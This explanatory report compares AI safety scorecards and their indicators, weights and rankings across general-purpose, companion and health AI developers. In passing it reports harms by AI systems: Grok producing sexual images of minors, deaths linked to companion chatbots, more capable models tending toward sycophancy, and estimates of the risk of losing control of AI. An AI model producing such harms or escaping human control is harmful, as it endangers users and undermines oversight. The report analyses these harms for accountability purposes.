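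The reviewers' comments partly explain the grades. OpenAI had some of the best benchmark results for current harms, but reviewers also pointed to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, and it got a C. Meta had a whistleblowing policy that was reasonable on paper but lost credit for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging the company. xAI got an F for current harms after Grok produced sexual images of minors. It also didn't return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so reviewers had less information.

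The two new indicators covered major safety incidents and military use of AI, and reviewers applied the second unevenly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all sought defence work, but the Institute says reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. They criticised its Pentagon work and a reported link between its model and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic still got the highest grade for current harms, a B-.

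### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies publish about their foundation models (large general-purpose models). It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company scores one point for each item it discloses in enough detail. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on the flagship models they had in May 2025.

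Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, a good rate for judgements like these. The companies could then respond with corrections and new information, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average during this stage.

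IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) came next, and all three mainly sell to businesses. xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. A teenager choosing a chatbot is unlikely to ask where its training data came from, but Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

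Seven companies prepared their own reports, which averaged 54 points. The researchers prepared the other six from public sources, and those averaged 25. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a company can disclose new information in its report, while an outsider can find only what is already public. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that depend on something already public, such as whether a company has released its model for download. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six on these, and the others averaged 3.5.

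According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding down), but the indicators also changed, so most of the fall is not evidence that companies became more secretive. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 36 were revised and 55 are new. Some are deliberately harder. For example, a company used to get a point for almost any clear description of what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for.

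The mix of companies changed too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered the index in 2025 with an average of 21.5, which pulled the overall average down. The nine companies in both editions lost only about 6 points on average. That figure combines falls at Mistral (37 points) and Meta (29) with gains at IBM (31) and Writer (16), and it includes the effect of harder indicators.

Some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much data it had trained on and OpenAI named its computing supplier, but neither did so for its 2025 model. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

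### SaferAI's ratings and the Partnership on AI's review

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scores the promises in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological attack.

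One researcher scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". The criteria are grouped into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Criteria have different weights within each area, and each area counts for a quarter of the total.

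Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. A company could still reach 51% by matching the highest scorer on each criterion.

A high score doesn't show that a company keeps its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Their ratings are already somewhat dated, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework they had scored. SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

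The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, looks at what developers publish about their models' effects after release. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess 13 organisations on four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The researchers divided these practices into 19 smaller processes, according to AIhub's *report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

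This review can't contribute to a ranking of companies because it rates only two groups, "practice leaders" and the rest of the field. It rates each group's progress as limited, moderate or significant. The leaders made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest made only limited progress on reporting incidents. The summary rates their progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. The main finding is that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

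### Where the rankings agree and differ

The table includes every company that appears in at least two of the three scorecards with individual scores. Of these companies, the Institute left out only Amazon.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, 2026 (A = 4.0) | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 33% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 41 | 20% |
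| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 21% |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 | No framework |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 | No framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 | No framework |
| Amazon | Not included | 39 | 18% |

Five companies have all three scores. The Future of Life Institute ranks them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. The Transparency Index swaps OpenAI and Google, and SaferAI swaps Google DeepMind and Meta. For the eight companies that both the Institute and the Transparency Index scored, the rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 means an identical order.

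The rankings differ most for DeepSeek, which ranks seventh of those eight with the Institute and fourth in the Transparency Index. DeepSeek is fairly open about how it builds its models and much less open about safety. In the Transparency Index, it got three of four points for basic information about the model and four of nine for computing power, but only one of five for risks and none of seven for monitoring after release. The Institute's reviewers gave little credit for openness about how models are built, and they graded DeepSeek F for both risk assessment and safety frameworks.

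OpenAI has almost the opposite profile. It got no points for computing power or information about the model, but three of five for risks and four of five for safeguards built into the model. These ten indicators on risks and safeguards come closest to measuring evaluation transparency, so they are a better guide than the total out of 100 to how openly a company reports its safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tie on them with 7 points, followed by Google (3), DeepSeek (2), Meta (1) and Mistral (1). Alibaba and xAI get none.

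SaferAI's one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is too small to matter, but it shows how a framework's wording affects its grade. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta for describing specific ways its models could cause a catastrophe, and they mark Google DeepMind down for vague wording about what it "may" do. They score only the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, an older scorecard that also covered research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, so Meta may write clearer commitments but do less safety work.

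The scorecards' agreement at the top and bottom is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share evidence. The Future of Life Institute took the four indicators in its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and also used the evidence SaferAI had collected, though its own reviewers did the grading. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- in that domain. All three scorecards also rely mostly on documents that companies choose to publish, so companies that publish a lot have an advantage in each.

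### What the indicators measure

Only two of the Institute's 37 indicators come close to measuring investment. The table sorts all 37 by what they mainly measure, though some could go in more than one row. For example, published research is a product of investment, and the four safety framework indicators concern practices that a company has promised but may not follow.

| What it measures | Number | Indicators |
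|---|---|---|
| Investment | 2 | Technical safety research; support for outside safety researchers |
| Publication | 9 | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities; strategy for existential safety; access to the whistleblowing policy; system prompts; descriptions of intended model behaviour; reports to the G7; response to the Institute's survey; incident reporting; openness about extreme risks |
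| Practice | 21 | Tests for dangerous abilities; human uplift trials; independent review; external testing; bug bounties; protection against removal of safeguards; watermarks; privacy; military use; four parts of the safety framework; internal monitoring; company structure; quality of the whistleblowing policy; treatment of whistleblowers; signing the EU code; the 2024 Seoul safety commitments; endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence; lobbying on safety laws |
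| Outcome | 5 | Four sets of safety benchmarks; record of major incidents |

The other scorecards are narrower. All 100 indicators in the Transparency Index measure whether companies publish information, even when that information is about a cost or a safeguard. SaferAI's 65 criteria measure practices as companies describe them in their frameworks. The Partnership on AI also measures whether companies publish information, including about outcomes such as incidents.

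### How little concerns money or staff

The Institute's two investment indicators cover the research a company publishes and the help it gives to outsiders, such as funding, mentoring and access to models. Neither measures the size of a budget or a team. The Institute asked about staff in its survey, but only Z.ai gave a headcount. The Institute says it can't assess some important spending, such as what companies pay to protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

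A company's safety staff can still affect its grade through a reviewer's judgement. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety frameworks, but both got a D- rather than an F in that domain, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. The Institute also criticised xAI for showing no evidence of a "meaningful safety team". A company gets credit in these judgements for having a team that outsiders know about, whatever its size.

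Three indicators in the Transparency Index could reveal something about investment: what a model cost to build, how the staff who work on it are organised, and how computing power is divided between teams. None of them covers the share devoted to safety. IBM estimated that its model had cost $10 million, with $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the main training run and later training. Writer reported $7 million to $8 million, mostly for computing power. Neither company listed any safety spending separately, and no other company gave a total cost.

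SaferAI's closest criterion to staffing is whether a company has a dedicated executive responsible for risk. The median score was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the 12 companies also scored 0% on internal audit. These criteria measure whether a company has assigned someone a job, but not the size of their team or budget.

A developer could therefore double its safety staff without changing its score in the Transparency Index or SaferAI's ratings, unless it also published something new. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* points out that only developers can reliably report their financial costs and content moderation labour. It also found, through interviews, that companies often give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator.

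### Companion-app firms and health AI companies

No published scorecard appears to compare general-purpose, companion and health AI developers on safety investment and evaluation transparency. New scorecards tend to cover the same large developers. For example, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions an April 2026 UC Berkeley assessment of risk management at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others.

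Existing scorecards provide little coverage of companion-app firms. The first Transparency Index, in 2023, scored Inflection AI, which made Pi, a chatbot marketed as a supportive personal companion. Inflection scored well below the average of 37, and the 2025 edition left it out. SaferAI might also have scored Inflection and MiniMax, which owns the companion app Talkie. Both companies promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework, but neither had done so by the time of Stelling and colleagues' study.

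The Future of Life Institute does not grade Character.AI. However, its reviewers cited lawsuits over deaths linked to Character.AI's chatbot when they assessed Google DeepMind, whose parent company has ties to Character.AI. The deaths could therefore lower Google DeepMind's grade, even though it did not run the app.

Common Sense Media's safety ratings cover all three kinds of company, and Safe Space Alliance's cover companions and general assistants, but both mainly assess how products behave. Regulators have asked comparable questions about staff and testing, but the answers eSafety has published cover only four companion-app firms, and the FTC doesn't appear to have published the answers to its order.

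For health AI companies, the nearest equivalent to the Transparency Index is the audit of medical devices by Lin and colleagues. Someone could score each company by counting how many of the items in the audit, such as sample size, appear in its device summaries. The scores would cover only FDA-cleared devices, so Hippocratic AI and OpenEvidence would probably be missing. They also couldn't be compared with the Transparency Index's scores out of 100, because a summary of a stroke detector doesn't need to include a system prompt or a bioweapons test.

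## What goes wrong when different developers are put in one ranking

A single list of all three kinds of developer would help a parent who wants to know whether Nomi or ChatGPT is the bigger worry, or a hospital choosing between OpenEvidence and a general-purpose model. But scorecards already have trouble ranking general-purpose developers, which are relatively similar companies. Most of the problems get worse when the list also includes companion-app and health AI companies.

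### Silence counts as failure

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks have this problem by design. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the principle, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company that audits its safety work thoroughly but leaves audits out of its framework would get 0% for internal audit.

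Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero could mean that a company's documents were inadequate or that the researchers found none. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got zero for protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, though some of them may protect their weights well and keep the details private for security reasons.

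The Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence when they graded how companies treat whistleblowers. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. All three companies got an F for governance. Alibaba Cloud ranked above them with a D-, although reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower. This order could be reasonable, because the governance grade also covers company structure.

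One defence of these scores is that companies can end their silence whenever they like. Wang and colleagues note that every indicator on protecting weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably publish as much without making their weights easier to steal. Silence is also the right thing to penalise if a ranking measures evaluation transparency. Nomi tests its models for self-harm but publishes no results, so it deserves a zero for publication but not for practice. A scorecard that combines the two can't give Nomi a zero for publication without also giving it a zero for practice.

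### Indicators that don't fit the firm

Nomi has seven employees and gets most of its models from other companies. Under the Future of Life Institute's method, reviewers would grade it on its tests for bioweapons and its plans for AI that exceeds human abilities. A companion-app firm would score 2.0, just below Google DeepMind's 2.01, if it got an A for current harms, governance and information sharing but an F for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, the three domains that mostly concern catastrophe. It would get that score despite an excellent record on nearly everything its users are likely to care about.

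This has already happened on a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the companies they marked on protecting model weights largely don't develop models. They also found the opposite error with watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated images and audio. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for it, but only eight make models that produce either. Watermarking accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so a company that doesn't generate images or audio could still earn 13% of the total from it, the same as the overall score of Apple, which does generate images.

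One of the 16 was Inflection AI, which made the companion chatbot Pi. It scored 36.7%, the same as Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI, which have very little in common with it. Inflection got zero for protecting its weights and full marks for watermarking. But only Inflection and Google earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. OpenAI, which came first with 83.3%, failed this indicator, although it is probably the most important of the 30 for a companion-app firm.

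A scorer could mark such items "not applicable" and average the rest. The Future of Life Institute does something similar when it notes that three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country, so that reviewers can overlook their absence from a G7 reporting scheme. This works when one or two items don't apply. If most don't, the scorer is in effect judging companies on different items, and there is little reason to compare their scores.

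### Harms without a common unit

The Future of Life Institute's grade for current harms combines benchmark results, watermarking, privacy, deaths, sexual images of minors and military use. Anthropic's B- and xAI's F depend partly on how reviewers judged the strike on a school in Iran and Grok's sexual images of minors. The strike reportedly killed around 120 children, but Anthropic's chief executive said that a human had made the final decision and that he did not know how the company's model had been used. Both grades are defensible, because Anthropic's part in the strike is uncertain while Grok generated the images. But there is no agreed rule for weighing the strike against the images, and a different panel might have graded Anthropic far lower.

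Expected deaths could serve as a common unit for at least the most serious harms, but catastrophic risks are hard to estimate. Stuart Russell, one of the Institute's reviewers, wants companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control of AI is no more than one in a hundred million, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports his complaint that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten, or even one in three.

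If loss of control would kill all 8 billion people alive, a risk of one in a hundred million would mean 80 expected deaths, and a risk of one in ten would mean 800 million. Public Citizen lists eleven suicides attributed to companions and similar products. Those deaths would be a substantial part of the total at the lower estimate but a negligible part at the higher one, where companion-app firms would look almost harmless beside any general-purpose developer. The ranking would therefore depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

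### Protections a firm did not pay for

Many companion-app firms use other developers' models, so some of their products' safety comes from their suppliers. One firm might rent a model that mishandles 5% of conversations about suicide and add no protections. Another might download a free model that mishandles 40% and build filters that cut the rate to 10%. The first firm's users would be safer, but the second firm would have invested more in safety, so their order in a single ranking would depend on which of these counts for more.

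Developers start with different levels of protection. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst in Gray Swan's tests of AI agents. Chub AI, which takes all its models from online communities, probably starts with less protection than a firm that rents a leading closed model.

A company can also get credit for protections that governments provide. The Future of Life Institute writes that Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than the company's leadership on safety. A company can be blamed for another company's product too, as Google DeepMind was when reviewers cited lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbot.

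A ranking of outcomes should count a protection in full, because users have no reason to care who paid for it, but a ranking of investment should count only what the firm itself gave up. That is hard to measure when the firm rents its model. If the firm chooses a more expensive model because it is safer, the extra cost is a safety investment. But the more expensive model is usually better at conversation too, and outsiders can't tell which quality the firm was paying for.

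### How weights decide close ranks

Even with perfect indicators, someone has to decide how much each should count, and that choice can change the ranking. The Future of Life Institute gives its six domains equal weight, which puts Meta well ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. On current harms alone, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (both C-) rank above Meta (D-).

The Institute publishes domain grades as letters, so testing other weights requires converting each letter to a range of scores. If the Institute rounds down, a C- means at least 1.7 but less than 2.0. The published grades are consistent with rounding down, because for all nine companies, the average of the lowest scores for the six letter grades is below the published overall score.

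The average for the other five domains can then be calculated from the overall score. Z.ai's 0.88 is an average of six domain scores, so those scores add up to 5.28. Subtracting 1.7 to 2.0 for current harms leaves 3.28 to 3.58, or an average of 0.66 to 0.72 for the other five. The table applies the same method to four companies, using the grades in the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Score for current harms | Average of the other five domains |
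|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | 0.7 to 1.0 | 1.38 to 1.44 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | 1.7 to 2.0 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | 1.7 to 2.0 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0 to 0.7 | 0.64 to 0.78 |

With all six domains, xAI trails Z.ai by 0.23 and Alibaba Cloud by 0.22. Without current harms, the three companies' ranges overlap. xAI could be anywhere from 0.12 ahead of Z.ai to 0.08 behind it, and we can't tell which company is ahead from the letter grades. So xAI is clearly behind both Chinese companies only when current harms are included.

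Giving current harms more weight also changes the order. That domain now counts for a sixth of the score. If it counted for half, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would both pass Meta, wherever their true scores fall within these ranges. A parent could reasonably choose that weighting, and someone worried mainly about bioweapons could reasonably leave the domain out.

First place is more secure. Anthropic leads in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI is slightly ahead. If the other five domains kept equal weights, risk assessment would have to count for more than half the score before OpenAI could come first.

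### The graders' judgement and interests

Even simple yes-or-no questions require judgement. Two researchers on the White House study scored every company independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, where random answers would agree on about half. On average, they disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators per company, while OpenAI finished only one indicator ahead of Anthropic. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

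Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted those steps, but a different team could easily have decided otherwise.

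Graders may also have interests of their own. The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group, and two of its ten indicators for information sharing concern its own requests. One is whether a company returned its survey. The other is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, listed among the Institute's own projects, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A third indicator covers lobbying on AI safety laws, and in February 2026 the Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. A company that thinks a ban would be a mistake could lose credit because of a political disagreement.

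The statement seems to have made little difference to the grades. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader in the index to sign it, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing. Anthropic got a B+ with signatures from six staff members and none from its leadership.

The influence of individual reviewers is harder to check. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether she grades differently from the academics. University researchers can have conflicts too. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House study, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that the team had settled all of the index's scores before he joined.

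A grader with a stake in the results can still be right. The Institute publishes the evidence its reviewers saw, so anyone who objects to the superintelligence indicator can ignore it and regrade the companies. This is much better than relying on companies' descriptions of themselves, since a company has more at stake in its grade than any outside grader does.

### Improving the score instead of the product

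The Future of Life Institute suggests on its website how companies can improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of its advice would require real changes, such as assessing the risks of using a model internally before most staff get access to it, but some mainly requires a document. For example, Z.ai could write and publish a whistleblower policy in a week without making its staff any safer if they spoke up. The Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud had all treated whistleblowers in ways that did not match their policies.

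Companies can also get better results on safety benchmarks without doing safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on tests of ability into one score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, closely tracked general ability and the amount of computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a bigger model for commercial reasons and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Tests of bias tracked ability much less, and more capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and weapons risk.

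These correlations come from old models, but the problem matters for any ranking that mixes kinds of developer. A general-purpose developer with a huge model would outscore a companion-app firm with a small one on many of these benchmarks even if neither had spent anything on safety. Its answers might be safer, since a model that knows more about drugs is less likely to recommend a fatal dose, but its higher score would not be evidence of safety investment.

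Scores can also mislead by ignoring how severe failures are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% did this, reducing safety to a pass or fail rate. Suppose a chatbot fails 100 questions, 95 through mild rudeness and five by explaining a suicide method. Its developer could fix 90 of the rude answers and cut the failure rate by 90% without changing any of the dangerous ones. Rudeness is also likely to be easier to fix, so a company that wants a better score has good reason to start there.

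In 2026, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused companies of "safety-washing" by marketing their products as safer than alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A scorecard with precise rankings may encourage such marketing by giving the winner something to advertise.

### Lessons from ratings of corporate conduct

Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct since the 1980s. Like a cross-type AI ranking, these ratings put different kinds of company, such as oil companies and banks, on one scale, and the agencies that produce them often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For credit ratings, which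 estimate how likely a borrower is to default, the correlation is 0.99.

To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices. They then estimated the weight each agency gave each category, which let them reproduce the agencies' overall ratings quite closely, and divided the disagreement into three parts. The table gives their results, with examples from the AI scorecards.

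| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share in ESG ratings | Example from AI scorecards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters measure the same thing differently | 56% | On external testing, the Transparency Index checks what a company discloses, while the Future of Life Institute also considers how much access testers had |
| Scope | Raters include different things | 38% | The Transparency Index covers water used in training, and the Institute doesn't |
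| Weights | Raters value the same things differently | 6% | The Institute gives safety frameworks a sixth of its score, while the Transparency Index has one indicator in 100 for risk thresholds |

The 6% for weights is a share of disagreement across hundreds of companies, so it is compatible with what happens to xAI when current harms are removed. A small change in weights can still reorder companies with nearly equal scores, and removing a whole domain is closer to a change of scope. If AI ratings work like ESG ratings, people designing a cross-type ranking should worry less about weights and more about counting the same things in the same way. Character.AI and Chai did not even count safety staff alike, though they are the same kind of firm and were answering the same regulator.

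Berg and colleagues also found that a "rater effect" accounts for 15% of the variation in category scores. A rater who gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in the others, perhaps because the rater has formed a good opinion of the company. A similar effect could have helped Anthropic lead five of the Institute's six domains, though Anthropic may also do better than its competitors. Nobody can test either explanation unless the Institute releases individual reviewers' grades.

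The AI scorecards agree more than ESG ratings do, but the correlation of 0.79 between the Future of Life Institute's scores and the Transparency Index's covers only eight companies, some of which have very different scores. It is much easier to agree that Anthropic publishes more than xAI than to agree on how to rank hundreds of large companies that all employ people to write sustainability reports.

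Finance has long experience with this problem and hasn't solved it. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) concludes that investors using ESG scores can't reliably tell companies that are cutting emissions from companies that have become good at disclosure. The same may be happening with AI developers as their system cards get longer, and safety is harder to measure than emissions, which can be counted in tonnes.

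### The case for scorecards anyway

The best argument for scorecards is that companies respond to them. In reports requested for the 2024 Transparency Index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. Every company also included in the 2023 edition published something new. New disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points. Some companies also set up internal processes for preparing these reports, which could make later disclosures easier.

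Much of this information was easy to provide. For example, several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, and others explained how they enforced their usage policies. Little of it concerned safety tests, and some of the gains didn't last. The episode is good evidence that a scorecard can get companies to publish more, but it doesn't show that their products became safer.

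The Future of Life Institute has had some success with its survey. Cumming reports that five leading companies took part in the winter 2025 edition, which the Institute presented as a first. Outsiders know only from the 2026 responses how late OpenAI's external testers finished their work on GPT-5.5, and that information is more useful than OpenAI's C grade.

Scorecards can also help campaigners put pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the Corporate Accountability Index, which has graded technology and telecoms companies on users' rights since 2015. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with companies and civil-society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use.

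Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), who documented the disagreement between ESG ratings, argue that the ratings are worth keeping because they contain a real signal despite the noise, especially about stock returns. They also oppose forcing every agency to use one standard method, because this would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. The same argument favours keeping several AI scorecards, even though their disagreements are inconvenient for anyone who wants a single answer.

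Scorecards probably influence companies near the bottom the most. In the 2025 Transparency Index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for the top. If that is right, companion-app firms could be among the most responsive, because they publish so little that they would start near the bottom.

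## Ways of ranking that avoid some of these errors

No ranking method removes all of these problems, but several remove one or two and have known drawbacks. A useful general guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the European Commission's research centre. It covers indexes that rank countries on things like innovation, and countries differ at least as much as AI companies do. The handbook doesn't argue for or against such indexes, but it recommends that their makers define what they want to measure, document every choice and attach uncertainty bounds to the ranks.

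### Separate lists for each kind of developer

The simplest fix is to rank general-purpose, companion and health AI developers in three separate lists. Raters would then compare Nomi with Character.AI and Replika, and would not grade it on bioweapons risk. They could also use detailed indicators that suit each product, such as how companions respond to talk of self-harm or the sample sizes in studies of medical devices.

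A parent choosing between Nomi and ChatGPT can't use separate lists to compare them. These lists also work better for products than for firms, because some companions, such as Grok's Ani, come from general-purpose developers.

"Health" may be too broad for one list, since a stroke detector and an answer engine for doctors have little in common. Cluster analysis, which the OECD handbook describes as a way to group countries by how similar their data are, could show whether the three labels put similar firms together. But the handbook warns against this type of analysis when there are few cases and many indicators, as there usually would be in a list of AI firms.

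### Minimum standards before any score counts

In an ordinary average, a good score in one area makes up for a bad score in another. Suppose one companion app scores 0.9 for age checks and 0.1 for handling talk of suicide, while another scores 0.5 for both. Both apps average 0.5, though many people would consider the first unfit for use.

One remedy in the handbook is the geometric mean. With two indicators, this means multiplying the scores and taking the square root, which gives the first app 0.3 and leaves the second at 0.5. The geometric mean also gives firms more reason to fix their weakest area. But a single zero makes the whole score zero, so with yes-or-no indicators most firms would tie for last.

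A minimum standard is blunter, because a firm that fails it gets no score. It suits duties where good work elsewhere shouldn't make up for a failure. For example, American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house when they find it. In their answers to eSafety, neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported such material to any authority. Based on those answers, both would fail a standard that required reporting. For health AI companies, the equivalent might be FDA clearance for any product that legally needs it.

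A minimum standard is difficult to set. eSafety considers it best practice to red-team every model, but accepts that some firms may lack the skills, money or staff to do it. Requiring it would exclude Nomi and Chub AI but pass a firm that ran one quick test on each model. A minimum standard also can't distinguish a firm that narrowly misses it from one that makes no effort.

### Dividing by users, staff or revenue

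The handbook recommends dividing by a measure of size, such as population or income, when comparing small countries with large ones. The table does this for the number of trust and safety staff that three companion-app firms reported for 30 September 2025. The ratios are approximate because the user, staff and revenue totals that have dates come from different points in 2025.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi |
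|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 dedicated; at most 7 |
| As a share of all staff | Unknown | 54% to 59% | 0% to 100% |
| Per million users | 1.85 | 0.65 to 1.1 | 0 to 7 |
| Per $10 million of yearly revenue | 12 | 1.6 | Unknown |

By safety headcount, the order is Character.AI, Chai, Nomi. Nomi's upper figure of seven assumes that its entire staff worked only on safety, which can't be true because they also had to run the app.

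It is unclear whether Chai or Character.AI has the larger share of its staff working on safety. Chai announced in March that it had 12 employees, all engineers (CHAI, 2025), and a later announcement mentions 11 engineers. Its 6.5 safety staff would be 54% to 59% of those totals, but this is probably too high because the 6.5 includes contractors and the totals seem not to. eSafety describes Character.AI's 37 safety staff as "a substantial portion of overall staff" but doesn't give the total. Using Chai's 54% to 59%, Character.AI would rank above Chai if it had fewer than about 63 staff and below it if it had more than about 68.

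Character.AI ranks above Chai on safety staff per million users. The investment-research site Sacra puts Character.AI at 20 million monthly users and Chai at about 6 million. Chai claims over 10 million users without stating a period, which would lower its ratio further. Nomi could come first or last. According to the website NeuronFeed, which is not a strong source, Nomi has claimed more than a million users in total. If it had exactly a million, its seven employees would need to spend 26% of their time on safety to match Character.AI.

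Revenue is a worse divisor. Character.AI's ratio is more than seven times Chai's, partly because Character.AI earned so little from so many users. Sacra estimates its annualised revenue at $30 million in July 2025, while Chai, with fewer users, reported $40 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports from the bankruptcy papers that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025 and that its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. A firm in that position can improve its ratio just by losing subscribers. Chai, by contrast, had over $100 million in yearly revenue and about 15 staff by July 2026 (CHAI, 2026). If its safety staff had stayed at 6.5, revenue growth alone would have lowered its ratio by about 60%.

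Dividing by users is also flawed, because a large firm can reasonably have fewer safety staff per user. A filter for suicidal messages, for example, costs about the same to design for one million users as for 20 million. The ratios also go out of date quickly. Character.AI has since cut its headcount and told the bankruptcy court that many employees left because they doubted its future, so the figure of 37 is probably too high now.

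### A weighted sum with many sets of weights

Most scorecards use some form of weighted sum, S = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is a firm's score on indicator i, wᵢ is that indicator's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The scorer multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

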